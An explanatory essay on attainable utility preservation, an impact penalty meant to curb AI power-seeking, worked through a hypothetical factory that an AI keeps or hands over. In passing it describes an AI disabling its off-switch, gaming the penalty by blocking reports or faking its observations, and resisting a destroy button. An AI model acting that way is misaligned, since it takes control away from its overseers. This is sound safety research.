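# How attainable utility preservation scores assets an AI builds and hands to human owners

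## What attainable utility preservation measures

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting how much an AI system changes the world, and its own position in it, while doing a job. Alexander Matt Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed it in 2018. AUP subtracts a penalty from the AI's ordinary task reward. The more an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals, which designers can pick at random, the larger the penalty. Much of the interest in AUP comes from the hope that the penalty will discourage an AI from gathering power, without anyone having to write down what people value.

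Suppose a company asks an AI to build a factory that can make goods for many different purposes. The AI buys the land, designs and builds the plant, and hands it over to the company. The AI seems to have gained power if it still runs the machines, but not if the company's staff run the same machines and the AI has no way to regain access. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) turns the question of whether the AI has gained power into a calculation, and the result depends on what the AI could still get the factory to do.

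### The formula

AUP takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including what stands on the building site, how much money the AI has, and who holds the keys. An *action* is anything the AI can do at one step, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state. The reward function for the actual job (here, building the factory) is the AI's *assigned goal*. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.996, a reward 100 steps away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one. The *no-op*, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing.

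The central quantity in AUP is the *Q-value*, or, more plainly, the "attainable score". For a goal *i*, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward that the AI would collect on that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. Turner compares attainable scores to the additional dollars you could get within a year if you set your mind to it, as opposed to the dollars you already hold.

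Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the version of the penalty that most later work starts from. The designers supply a set of *auxiliary goals*, reward functions that serve only for measurement. For each one, they take the AI's attainable score after the proposed action, subtract its attainable score after doing nothing, and drop the sign:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

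The raw size of this sum means little, because multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten without changing what any goal favours. So the designers divide by the total attainable score under inaction (all auxiliary rewards being positive), and a weight λ sets how much the result counts against the task reward *R*:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

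Suppose an AI is deciding whether to cut down a wood to clear the factory site, and it has just two auxiliary goals. One rewards standing trees and the other rewards open ground. If the AI does nothing, its attainable score is 10 on each goal. If it cuts down the wood, the scores become 4 and 13. The changes of 6 and 3 add up to a penalty of 9, which is divided by the scale of 20 to give a ratio of 0.45. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the AI loses about 0.3 from its task reward for cutting down the wood.

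The gain in open ground added to the penalty because Turner and colleagues counted rises as well as falls. They included rises so that the penalty would cover an AI avoiding shutdown. An AI about to be switched off can attain almost nothing if it does nothing, so avoiding shutdown only raises its scores, and a penalty on falls alone would miss it.

In the 2019 test worlds, the agent never finished its task when the weight λ was above 1. Finishing ended the game and set every auxiliary score to zero, so the penalty for finishing equalled the whole scale, and a task reward of 1 shrank to 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as how strongly the designers suspect they have written the wrong reward function.

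Two features of $Q_i$ matter a great deal once an AI hands something over. The first is that $Q_i$ is hypothetical. The AI never pursues the auxiliary goals, so its score on "make as many bricks as possible" is what it *could* get if it switched to making bricks from now on. An AI with no plan to misuse a factory therefore still incurs a penalty if the factory would make such a switch more rewarding.

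The mathematics divides the world into the AI's actions and everything else, so people and their responses to those actions count as part of the environment. If the best way to get bricks made is to ask the factory's manager, then $Q_i$ already accounts for the manager's likely answer. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner illustrated the difference between having more and fewer options with a trip to the grocery store. You can ring a friend and ask for a lift, or you can ring and end the friendship. The friend's willingness to drive is one of the things you can draw on. Similarly, an AI's attainable scores can depend on a great deal that it neither owns nor operates.

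### From side effects to power

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner's first account of the method, began with people's abilities rather than the AI's. Earlier proposals had tried to measure an AI's impact by how much it changed the physical world, which makes it hard to decide which changes count. Turner proposed that an event has impact when it changes our ability to achieve our goals. Painting one car pink barely changes that ability, but covering the universe in pink cars leaves little for anything else. On this view, using up resources and acquiring them both have impact, because resources help achieve a wide range of goals.

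But nobody knows how to compute what humanity could achieve, so the post used the AI's own attainable scores as a proxy. Everything AUP implies about handovers stems from that substitution. On AXRP, Turner partly defended it by saying that designers know the AI's available actions, whereas it is hard to write down everything a human can do. He added that as long as people can correct the AI, and the AI remains able to do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly things can go for them. He conceded that the AI's abilities only loosely match a person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

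The defence also covers only losses. A company that receives a factory can do far more than before, while the abilities of the AI that built it may rise, fall or stay the same. The proxy gives no reason to expect the two to change together. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) develops a different way of protecting people from harm and contrasts it with AUP, in which the protected futures are the agent's own options.

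The 2018 post contains a theorem that shows why Turner thought the penalty would be hard to evade. It covers every computable goal defined over the AI's history of actions and observations. If an action improves the AI's prospects on its assigned goal compared with doing nothing, it must also change the AI's prospects on at least one other goal, and so incur some penalty. That change may be small, though, and in practice designers can check only a handful of goals.

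By 2019 the purpose had become more modest. *Conservative Agency* treats writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers write one, the AI acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. In the meantime, the AI must not do damage that no correction can undo. The paper's running example is a robotic factory assistant. The designers can correct it if it goes to the wrong place, but smashing a machine that makes many kinds of widget would make many objectives harder to achieve, very likely including the one the designers should have written. The aim here is to avoid side effects, and the AI's future abilities matter because the designers will want to use them.

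The emphasis moved again in 2020 with Turner's sequence of posts *Reframing Impact*. The main danger it describes is an AI that gains power because power helps with almost any goal, and AUP becomes a way to remove that incentive. Later in the sequence, Turner also tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the assigned goal itself. In 2021, Turner said on AXRP that the greatest loss from a very capable AI would come from its taking power from us, not from broken vases. In one of the sequence's examples, the penalty is meant to stop a paperclip-making AI from building lots of factories for its own production, and to favour modest improvements in its efficiency. A single factory built on request and given away matches neither the factories nor the efficiency improvements. The shift of aim makes it a harder case, because a large and welcome change in the world need not increase the AI's power.

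### Why random goals might track power

Turner told AXRP that in 2019 there were only intuitions, and no formal explanation, for why an AI's ability to achieve gibberish goals should have anything to do with power or with anything people care about. One intuition was that abilities tend to go together. If you die, you can't achieve any of your goals, and if you become faster, you can probably achieve most of them better. The 2018 post had guessed that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters because they share a common "currency of power", meaning that whatever helps achieve one goal also helps achieve the others.

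The search for a better answer led to Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, who built a formal definition of power from average optimal value, meaning how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the first-pass version of the idea in a line:

$$\text{Power}(s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

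Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the best policy from state *s* for reward function *R*, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Using this definition, Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour the choice that keeps more options open. "Most" here means most of the versions of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way.

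A batch of random auxiliary goals is a small sample of possible reward functions, so the AI's attainable scores on the batch give a rough estimate of its power. The small sample is one reason the estimate is rough. Another is that power in this sense is an average, in which gains on some goals offset losses on others, whereas the AUP penalty adds up the absolute changes. When the AI felled the wood, its total attainable score dropped from 20 to 17, a change of 3, but the penalty was 9. AUP therefore responds when the AI becomes better at some goals and worse at others, as well as when its total ability rises or falls.

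*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power on which power helps with a wide range of final goals can rank all the options an agent might face. Some pairs of options are good for different things. AUP still gives each option in such a pair a number, but the comparison presumably reflects which auxiliary goals the designers happened to draw.

### How many goals the experiments needed

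The experiments came before most of this theory. For the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In one, taking the shortest path to the exit pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. In the others, the agent can bump into a pacing human, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that will destroy it, or block a pallet on its way to a person. Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the board. The agent learned its attainable scores on these goals by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Its performance was measured as 1 point for finishing the task, minus 2 if it caused the side effect.

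The default was 30 auxiliary goals, but when the researchers varied the number in the crate world, five were enough. They took this as evidence that attainable scores on different goals are correlated. Without that correlation, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". With a suitable baseline, a version of AUP that planned ahead got the best available outcome in all five worlds. This is limited evidence, since each board had only dozens of states and one possible side effect.

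The follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), tested AUP in a harder setting called SafeLife. Other researchers had built this suite of games on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, and a careless step can set off changes that keep spreading. The agent earns reward for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the green cells, which are used to measure side effects. The side-effect score is the distance between the green cells at the end of the game and the green cells as they would have been if the agent had left them alone.

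The agent could not feasibly have learned from random numbers assigned to billions of states. Instead, it acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data, to reduce what it had seen to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could score on that goal, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty applied, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For the task with randomly appearing cells, part of the training used an easier version. The researchers compared this agent with one that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

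| SafeLife task | The agent's job | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | create gray cells | 28% | higher |
| append-still | the same, among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | the same, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| prune-still-easy | remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

So one auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects substantially, with little or no loss of reward on three of the four tasks. The size of the benefit is less certain. In a separate sweep of settings on append-still-easy, the default version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. The goal was also not entirely random, because the autoencoder had picked up regularities in what the agent saw. When the researchers instead used a plain random projection of the screen as the auxiliary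 goal, it did well on append-spawn but only slightly reduced side effects elsewhere. Agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not explain it.

Neither study includes an owner who takes possession of anything. The human in the gridworlds is an obstacle that walks back and forth, and the SafeLife paper neither assumes nor models another agent. The experiments are evidence that AUP can detect damage using a few arbitrary goals, but how it scores a factory that someone else owns has to be derived from the formula.

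### Where the method stands in 2026

Turner became less hopeful about AUP soon after these results. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Turner still thought it might stop a robot from breaking things, but was no longer excited about using it to make a very powerful AI safe. Even if firms could control an AI's impact perfectly, competition would give each of them a reason to allow a little more. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis that collects this work, Turner (2022) states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

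Turner raised a more basic caveat the same year in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It argued that a system trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value its reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function is not well understood as a statement of which outcomes are better. Reward shapes the system during training, but the system may end up pursuing something else. Turner has since added warnings to this effect at the top of several old AUP posts. The calculation is still valid, since $Q_i$ is well defined for any reward function, whatever drives the AI. A planner that explicitly computes the AUP reward and picks the action with the best total will also behave as the formula implies. But a neural network trained on the AUP reward will not necessarily keep avoiding power in situations unlike its training.

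Researchers still use the penalty, usually with changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a similar term that counts only decreases. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the attainable scores with ratings from a panel of overseers, such as smaller AI models. They also adjust λ as the system runs to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

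The most ambitious reuse is by Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility functions and weights them so that the earlier ones win any conflict: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, keep impact low, and only then do the task. The fourth is an extension of AUP to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world and holds probabilistic beliefs about it. In the single-round case the penalty is

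$$\text{Penalty} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left| \bar{u}_i(\text{after}) - \bar{u}_i(\text{before}) \right|$$

where each of the *k* auxiliary functions $u_i$ rates states from 0 to 1, for example by whether the off-switch still works, and $\bar{u}_i$ is the rating the agent expects on average, given what it believes about the state before or after acting. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for such an agent always waits for human approval, leaves the switch alone and says only true things. For many rounds, with utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly, a further theorem bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step.

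This measurement differs from the 2019 one in a way that matters for a factory. The functions $u_i$ rate the current state of the world, not the best the AI could achieve from it, unless a designer chooses functions that capture the latter. The comparison is with the world as it stands, because "doing nothing" in Nayebi's definition leaves everything unchanged. The multi-round theorem counts any round with a penalty above zero as a failure. Read literally, this means an AI that lays the first course of bricks has failed if the bricks change the value of any auxiliary function, regardless of who will own the building. Nayebi lists extending the low-impact term to robotics and code generation as work in progress, and estimates that current AUP signals work at a length of roughly 4,000 tokens of chat, well short of what an agent that uses tools for hours would need.

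## Scoring a factory the AI keeps and one it hands over

A hypothetical factory can be set to make bricks, tiles or pipes, or to stand idle. Each auxiliary goal gives each of these four settings its own random value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, one goal might give 0.4 to idle, 0.2 to bricks, 0.9 to tiles and 0.6 to pipes. Before the factory is built, the site produces nothing, so that situation has the same value as the idle setting under every goal. The figures below come from the formula, not from an experiment.

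We also assume that building takes the AI no time or resources, and we give all scores per time step. This choice of unit doesn't affect the penalty, because with γ = 0.996, a reward of *v* at every step adds up to an attainable score of 250*v*, and the same factor of 250 appears in the scale and cancels out.

### What the AI gains by keeping the factory

Without a factory, the AI's only option is idle, so its attainable score on each goal is the value that goal assigns to idle. The average over many goals is 0.5.

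If the AI builds the factory and keeps it, it can pick the best setting for whichever goal it might pursue. On the goal above, its attainable score rises from 0.4 to 0.9, because it could make tiles. To find the average over all goals, note that the chance of all four values falling below some number *x* is $x^4$. The expected value of the highest one is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^4)\,dx = \tfrac{4}{5}$$

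Keeping the factory raises the AI's average attainable score from 0.5 to 0.8. For a quarter of the goals, idle has the highest value, so the AI gains nothing on them. It doesn't lose on any goal, because it can always leave the machines off.

### What remains after a handover

Now suppose the AI gives the factory to a company whose staff decide what it makes. The AI may still have some way of influencing them. Let *p* be the *channel strength*, the chance that the AI, if it were pursuing some goal, could get the factory used as that goal requires. With chance *p* it gets the best setting, worth 0.8 on average. Otherwise the owners choose for reasons of their own, which have nothing to do with the AI's random goals, and their choice is worth 0.5 on average. The AI's average attainable score is then

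$$0.8p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.3p$$

With a channel strength of 0.1, the average is 0.53. The AI has gained 0.03 compared with having no factory, against 0.30 if it had kept the factory. Dividing by the scale of 0.5 and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.04 for the handover and 0.40 for keeping the factory. (These figures compare the finished arrangement with no factory at all. When the AI incurs the penalty depends on the baseline.)

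The tenfold difference doesn't depend on λ or on the scale. Turner and colleagues also let designers divide by the penalty for some mild action instead of the total attainable score, which would leave the ratio the same.

Designers can use this difference when they set λ. Suppose the AI earns a task reward of 1 once a working factory exists, whoever runs it, and 0 if it does nothing. Keeping the factory stops being worthwhile when λ exceeds 1.67, because the penalty is then larger than the reward. Handing it over with a channel strength of 0.1 remains worthwhile until λ reaches 16.7. Between those values, the AI would build the factory only if it then handed it over.

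If *p* is 1, meaning the company does whatever the AI suggests, the formula gives 0.8, the same as if the AI had kept the factory. If *p* is 0, it gives 0.5, the same as before the factory existed. The formula doesn't include legal ownership or the factory's value to its owners.

In the signed average, rises and falls cancel. The owners might make bricks every day, which would be good for some of the AI's random goals and bad for others. The AI is lucky on the goals that favour bricks, but it hasn't steered anything. Across all the goals, these gains and losses average out, so the factory adds to the AI's score only through channels.

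### When goals cover the whole world

The 2019 penalty counts both rises and falls in attainable score, so they don't cancel. Suppose again that the owners make bricks every day and the AI can't change that. The AI's attainable score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 on the goal that gives 0.4 to idle and 0.2 to bricks, and it rises on a goal that prefers bricks to idle. The AI has no more control over the site than before, but nearly every score has changed because the goals depend on the state of the world, which now includes bricks.

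The mean absolute change is 1/3, the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Rises and falls each contribute half of that, so the increase-only change averages 1/6 and the signed change averages 0.

| Arrangement | Signed average | Absolute change | Increase-only change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the factory | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Owners leave it idle, no channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
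| Owners make bricks, no channel | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Owners make bricks, *p* = 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 0.174 |
| Owners make bricks, *p* = 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.217 |

Under the absolute change, the AI gets a slightly larger penalty for giving the factory away completely (about 0.45) than for keeping it (about 0.40). The useful range of λ also disappears. The handover stops being worthwhile at a λ of 1.5 and keeping the factory at 1.67, so any λ high enough to stop the AI from keeping the factory would also stop it from building one for somebody else.

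Worse, the last two rows show that under the absolute change, the AI can *lower* its penalty by keeping some influence over the owners. Redirecting the factory would most improve the scores of goals that count bricks as bad, so even a small chance of doing so offsets part of their loss and leaves their scores closer to where they started. The effect continues until *p* is a little above 0.6. The increase-only change avoids this problem because it rises steadily with *p*, although it starts from 0.167 rather than zero.

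The comparison depends on how many settings the factory has. A factory with *n* settings is worth *n*/(*n*+1) on average to an AI that controls it, so the penalty for keeping a factory grows with its versatility, while the penalty for a clean handover stays at 1/3. With five settings the two penalties are equal, and with ten, the penalty for keeping the factory is 0.41.

But the example also gives the AI nothing else to do, and correcting that has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI always has ten other activities available, and each goal gives a separate random value to every combination of activity and factory setting. This is closer to how the 2019 gridworlds worked. All the changes shrink, because the AI could already do well on most goals. Keeping a four-setting factory now scores about 0.067 and a clean handover about 0.087. The factory would need more than 23 settings before keeping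 it scored worse than handing it over. So the absolute change doesn't reliably separate the two cases, and which one scores higher depends on the details.

The AI also incurs a smaller penalty for giving the factory to people it can't predict well. An attainable score is an expectation, so if the AI thinks the owners are equally likely to make bricks, tiles or pipes, it uses the average of the three values. Averages of random values tend to be closer to 0.5 than single values are, so the mean absolute change drops from 0.333 to about 0.278.

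### Choosing between the sums

One reason not to use the signed average is that it lets the AI offset gains in some abilities with losses in others. An AI could keep the factory, gaining 0.30, and throw away other abilities worth 0.30, for a total of zero. If designers subtracted the signed average from the task reward, the AI would also get extra reward for making itself weaker. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down, so a penalty based on the signed average would at least need a minimum of zero.

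Another reason is noise. The signed average is zero only over a very large number of goals. With the 30 goals of the 2019 experiments, and owners who make bricks, it would typically be off by about 0.07, more than twice the 0.03 that a one-in-ten channel contributes. Designers would need roughly 700 goals to reduce the error to half the channel's contribution. Five goals were enough in the crate world, but the damage there was a large loss of options. A weak channel produces a small gain among many larger changes that mostly cancel.

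Two worked examples in *Towards a New Impact Measure* show what each sum detects. In one, an agent with four auxiliary goals (painting the floor, leaving it unpainted, being in a closet, and staying out of it) can step through a one-way door into the closet. Once inside, it can no longer achieve two of the four, painting the floor and staying out, so the absolute change is 1/2, the signed average is −1/2 and the increase-only change is 0. In the other, an agent that expects people to shut it down with 95% probability considers disabling its off-switch. Doing so would raise its attainable score on each of its three auxiliary goals by 0.95, so all three sums are equal.

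So designers who mainly fear an AI that gains power lose little by counting only increases, at least in cases like the off-switch. But they give up the protection against closed doors and broken vases, which was the purpose of the 2019 paper. Turner and colleagues describe an earlier method, relative reachability, as counting only decreases. That would be a poor choice for assets, because the AI would incur no penalty for keeping the factory, since none of its scores fall, and a penalty of 1/6 for giving it to owners who make bricks.

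### When the AI never sees the factory

The problem with the absolute change depends on what the auxiliary goals are about. In the 2019 gridworlds, the goals were about the state of the board, but in *Towards a New Impact Measure* they were about the AI's own history of actions and observations.

Suppose the AI hands over the factory, moves on to another job in another city, and never receives any information that depends on what the factory does. Then, whatever plan the AI might follow, each possible sequence of observations is as likely with the factory making bricks as with no factory. The 2018 attainable score depends only on those likelihoods and the value that the goal gives to each sequence. So the score on every goal stays the same, and the signed, absolute and increase-only changes are all zero, however many bricks the owners make.

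This requires the AI to be *unable* to observe the factory, which is a strong assumption. If news of the bricks reaches the AI whatever it does, and the goals give random values to that news, the absolute change goes back to 1/3. If the AI can instead choose whether to look, it can pick the better of two random values, one for looking and one for not looking. The better of two random numbers averages 2/3, which is 1/6 above the original 0.5. The change is not negative for any goal, so the signed average is also 1/6. Under this version of the goals, a factory that the AI can visit but not influence still improves the AI's position, because the AI gains the option of looking at it.

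Goals based on observations also let the AI game the penalty. The 2018 post describes a device that works out which goal the AI is pursuing and shows it suitable observations, so that its attainable scores stay unchanged while the AI does what it likes in the world. With the factory, the AI could more simply prevent reports about the factory from arriving, which would lower the penalty without changing what the factory does.

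Either choice therefore has a drawback. Goals about the whole world are sensitive to anything the owners do with their factory, while goals about the AI's observations leave out whatever it can't see, including harm it causes without learning of it.

### Does the penalty count the owners' gain?

Readers of Turner's *Reframing Impact* sequence raised a version of this question in the comments under one of its posts. One asked whether, if knowledge is power, the penalty would forbid an AI designing a better solar cell from first reading a materials science textbook. Turner replied that it depends on how much power the AI gains from reading compared with other plans, and that the AI prefers plans that don't gain unnecessary power.

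Another reader added that a great new solar cell would make the AI's owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense. To this reader, AUP therefore seemed to forbid the AI from gaining power for its user as well as for itself, which would give people a reason to use AIs without the penalty. Turner answered that AUP forbids nothing outright, because it weighs the task score against the gain in power. Turner also said that an idealized version of AUP "doesn't directly penalize gaining power for the user", though whether it does so indirectly depends on how AUP is idealized.

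The four-setting factory supports Turner's reply for the idealized version, which penalizes changes in the AI's power as a whole. Suppose the factory raises the average score the owners can reach on a goal of their own from 0.5 to 0.8. The expression 0.5 + 0.3*p* doesn't include that gain, which can affect it only indirectly, by changing *p*. Richer owners may be able to do more for an AI that asks them for things, or they may have less reason to listen to it.

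The reader was closer to the truth about the 2019 penalty with goals about the whole world. An AI that gives its user a working factory incurs a substantial penalty, even with no channel. But the penalty depends on what the factory does, and the owners' wealth has no separate effect. If the owners receive the factory and leave it idle, they have the same new options, but the penalty is zero. If they already have a factory making bricks and the AI permanently breaks it, they are worse off, but the absolute change is 1/3 again.

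AUP would penalize an AI much more for publishing software than for delivering it to a single customer and keeping no copy, because anyone can use published software, including the AI that wrote it. If the AI writes a codebase with the same four uses as the factory and publishes it, the AI can put the code to whichever use its goal requires, so *p* is 1 and the AI's average score is 0.8. This counts against the reader's guess that AUP might suit open-source projects because they don't enrich one person at the expense of others.

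Turner conceded the point about competition, but expected idealized AUP agents to remain competitive on tasks of limited scope, such as construction. That seems right for building a factory and giving it away if AUP uses the signed average, but with the absolute change it would require a fairly low λ.

### Measures that score people's power instead

If we care about the owners' gain, we could measure it, as several researchers have proposed. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the agent's reward for how well others can expect to do after the agent has finished, weighted by a "caring coefficient". Its test world includes a factory with a single key that agents can store in only two places, so where one agent leaves the key affects the next agent.

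In the four-setting example, the basic reward defined by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues is higher for the handover. The owners can expect 0.8 with the factory and 0.5 without it, so handing it over earns the AI an extra 0.3 times the caring coefficient. They also define a cautious variant, in which the AI loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. This variant scores the two arrangements equally, because the owners had no factory at the start and are no worse off if the AI builds one and locks them out. Neither reward takes channels into account, because in this model the AI finishes acting before the others begin.

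Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that AUP measures what actions foreclose "from the agent's perspective". Their alternative comes from an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. It asks how many different outcomes a person could bring about, and how reliably. For each possible goal *g*, let $V(g)$ be the probability that the person achieves it if they try, given how the AI will actually behave. With the setting that the two researchers prefer, the person's power in bits is

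$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so two options that always work count for more than four that each work half the time. In the factory example, the owners have four possible goals, one for each setting. If they own the factory and can always get the setting they want, the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits. With no factory, the only outcome they can get is idle, and their power is 0 bits. If an AI runs the factory and picks settings at random, each outcome has a probability of 1/4 whatever the owners do, and their power is −2 bits.

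| Arrangement | Owners' power, after Heitzig and Potham | AI's average attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| No factory | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Owners run it, AI has no channel | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| AI runs it, bound to obey the owners | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| AI runs it, always makes bricks | 0 bits | 0.8 |
| AI runs it, picks settings at random | −2 bits | 0.8 |

AUP measures what the AI *could* do with the factory, so it gives an obedient AI and a disobedient one the same score. Owners get what they choose whether they run the factory themselves or their AI runs it faithfully, so the measure of human power scores both cases the same. An AI that only maximizes its owners' power would therefore have no particular reason to complete the handover.

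Heitzig and Potham do give the AI one reason to give up control. They model people as cautious, planning for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. Suppose the AI has an override that always works but never intends to use it. The owners would expect to fail whatever setting they chose, so in the model they choose at random, and their power falls to −2 bits. If the AI makes a binding promise not to interfere, their power returns to 2 bits. An override that worked only one time in ten wouldn't have this effect, because the owners' chosen setting would still clearly be their best option. Heitzig and Potham say they assumed caution for the incentive it creates, not for realism.

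They also suggest a change that would favour a full handover. Designers could make the AI plan as though it always had a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or even tries to reduce people's power. The AI would then treat owners who depend on it to run their factory as less secure than owners who run it themselves.

The small gridworld in the 2025 paper is the closest any of these experiments comes to a handover. A locked door blocks a person's way, and only the AI can use the key. The AI never learns where the person wants to go, and its reward depends only on the person's power, with every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and one door, and the reward did not count anything the AI could do afterwards.

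An AI with this objective might also build a different factory, because people who sometimes choose the wrong setting can have too many settings. If the owners are five times as likely to pick the setting they want as any particular wrong one, the formula in Heitzig and Potham gives four as the best number of settings. If they are only three times as likely, it gives two. AUP doesn't account for how many settings the owners can handle. Versatility matters in AUP only because it gives the AI more incentive to keep the factory.

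The measure also addresses the worry about gains at other people's expense, which AUP does not. When Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power, they give extra weight to those with the least. With their chosen setting, if a neighbour goes from one bit of power to none, no gain to an owner who already has at least one bit can offset the loss. An AI that maximized this total would tend not to build a factory that left the neighbour with no choices, however useful it was to the company that ordered it.

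Protecting people's power can conflict with controlling the AI, though. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to allow a pause button in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people who rely on its help would lose that help for good. They also expect that it might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether that is a problem when people gain power as well. Suppose the AI hands over the factory but can still operate the whole plant remotely, and only the AI can work the pipe machinery. The owners have gone from one option to three, or from 0 bits to about 1.6, so their measured power has increased. The AI's average attainable score is 0.8, the same as if it had kept the factory.

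## When to measure: building, holding and handing over

The scores of 0.30 for keeping the factory and 0.03 for handing it over come from comparing a finished arrangement with an empty site. The 2019 formula instead scores each action as the AI takes it, and an AI that builds a factory to give away holds it in the meantime. How much this interval adds to the penalty depends on what the designers compare the AI's scores with and how long they wait before comparing.

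### Three baselines

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates two choices in any penalty of this kind. One is the *baseline*, the situation used for comparison, and the other is how to measure distance from it. The signed, absolute and increase-only changes are ways of measuring distance. Three baselines are common.

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the AI began, which here means the empty site. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be by now if the AI had never acted. The two differ whenever the world changes without the AI's help. Suppose a rival builder would have put up the same factory if the AI had declined the job. The inaction baseline already includes a factory in the owners' hands, so an AI that delivers one has changed little. With the starting-state baseline, even an AI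 that declines the job and does nothing can incur a penalty once the rival's factory starts making bricks, and it could reduce that penalty by obstructing the rival.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is what would happen if the AI did nothing now, given everything it has done so far. It is still used, as in the decrease-only penalty of *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature usually treats an inactive agent as a reference point for impact, not as a standard of good performance.

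The stepwise baseline also penalizes each change only once, when the AI causes it. With the other two baselines, the penalty recurs at every step while the world differs from the baseline.

### The penalty for giving up control

Here we use the stepwise baseline and a channel strength of 0.1 after the handover, and assume for now that the chance to build lapses if the AI doesn't take it. The AI's average attainable scores are then as follows.

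| Action | Score if the AI acts | Score if it does nothing | Signed | Absolute | Increase-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the factory | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hands it over | 0.53 | 0.80 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.03 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The handover doesn't raise the attainable utility of any goal, because an AI that can already pick any setting can't do better by letting somebody else pick. The absolute change is therefore 0.27 whatever the owners go on to make.

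The scale is 0.5 before the factory exists and 0.8 while the AI holds it. With λ at 0.67, using the absolute change therefore penalizes the AI about 0.40 for building the factory and another 0.23 for handing it over. An AI that keeps the factory is penalized only 0.40. Read literally, AUP penalizes the AI for giving up control. If the task reward arrives as soon as the factory works, the AI has no reason to complete the handover, and the extra penalty is a reason not to. Counting only increases removes the extra 0.23 but leaves the AI indifferent between keeping the factory and handing it over, since the increases total 0.30 either way.

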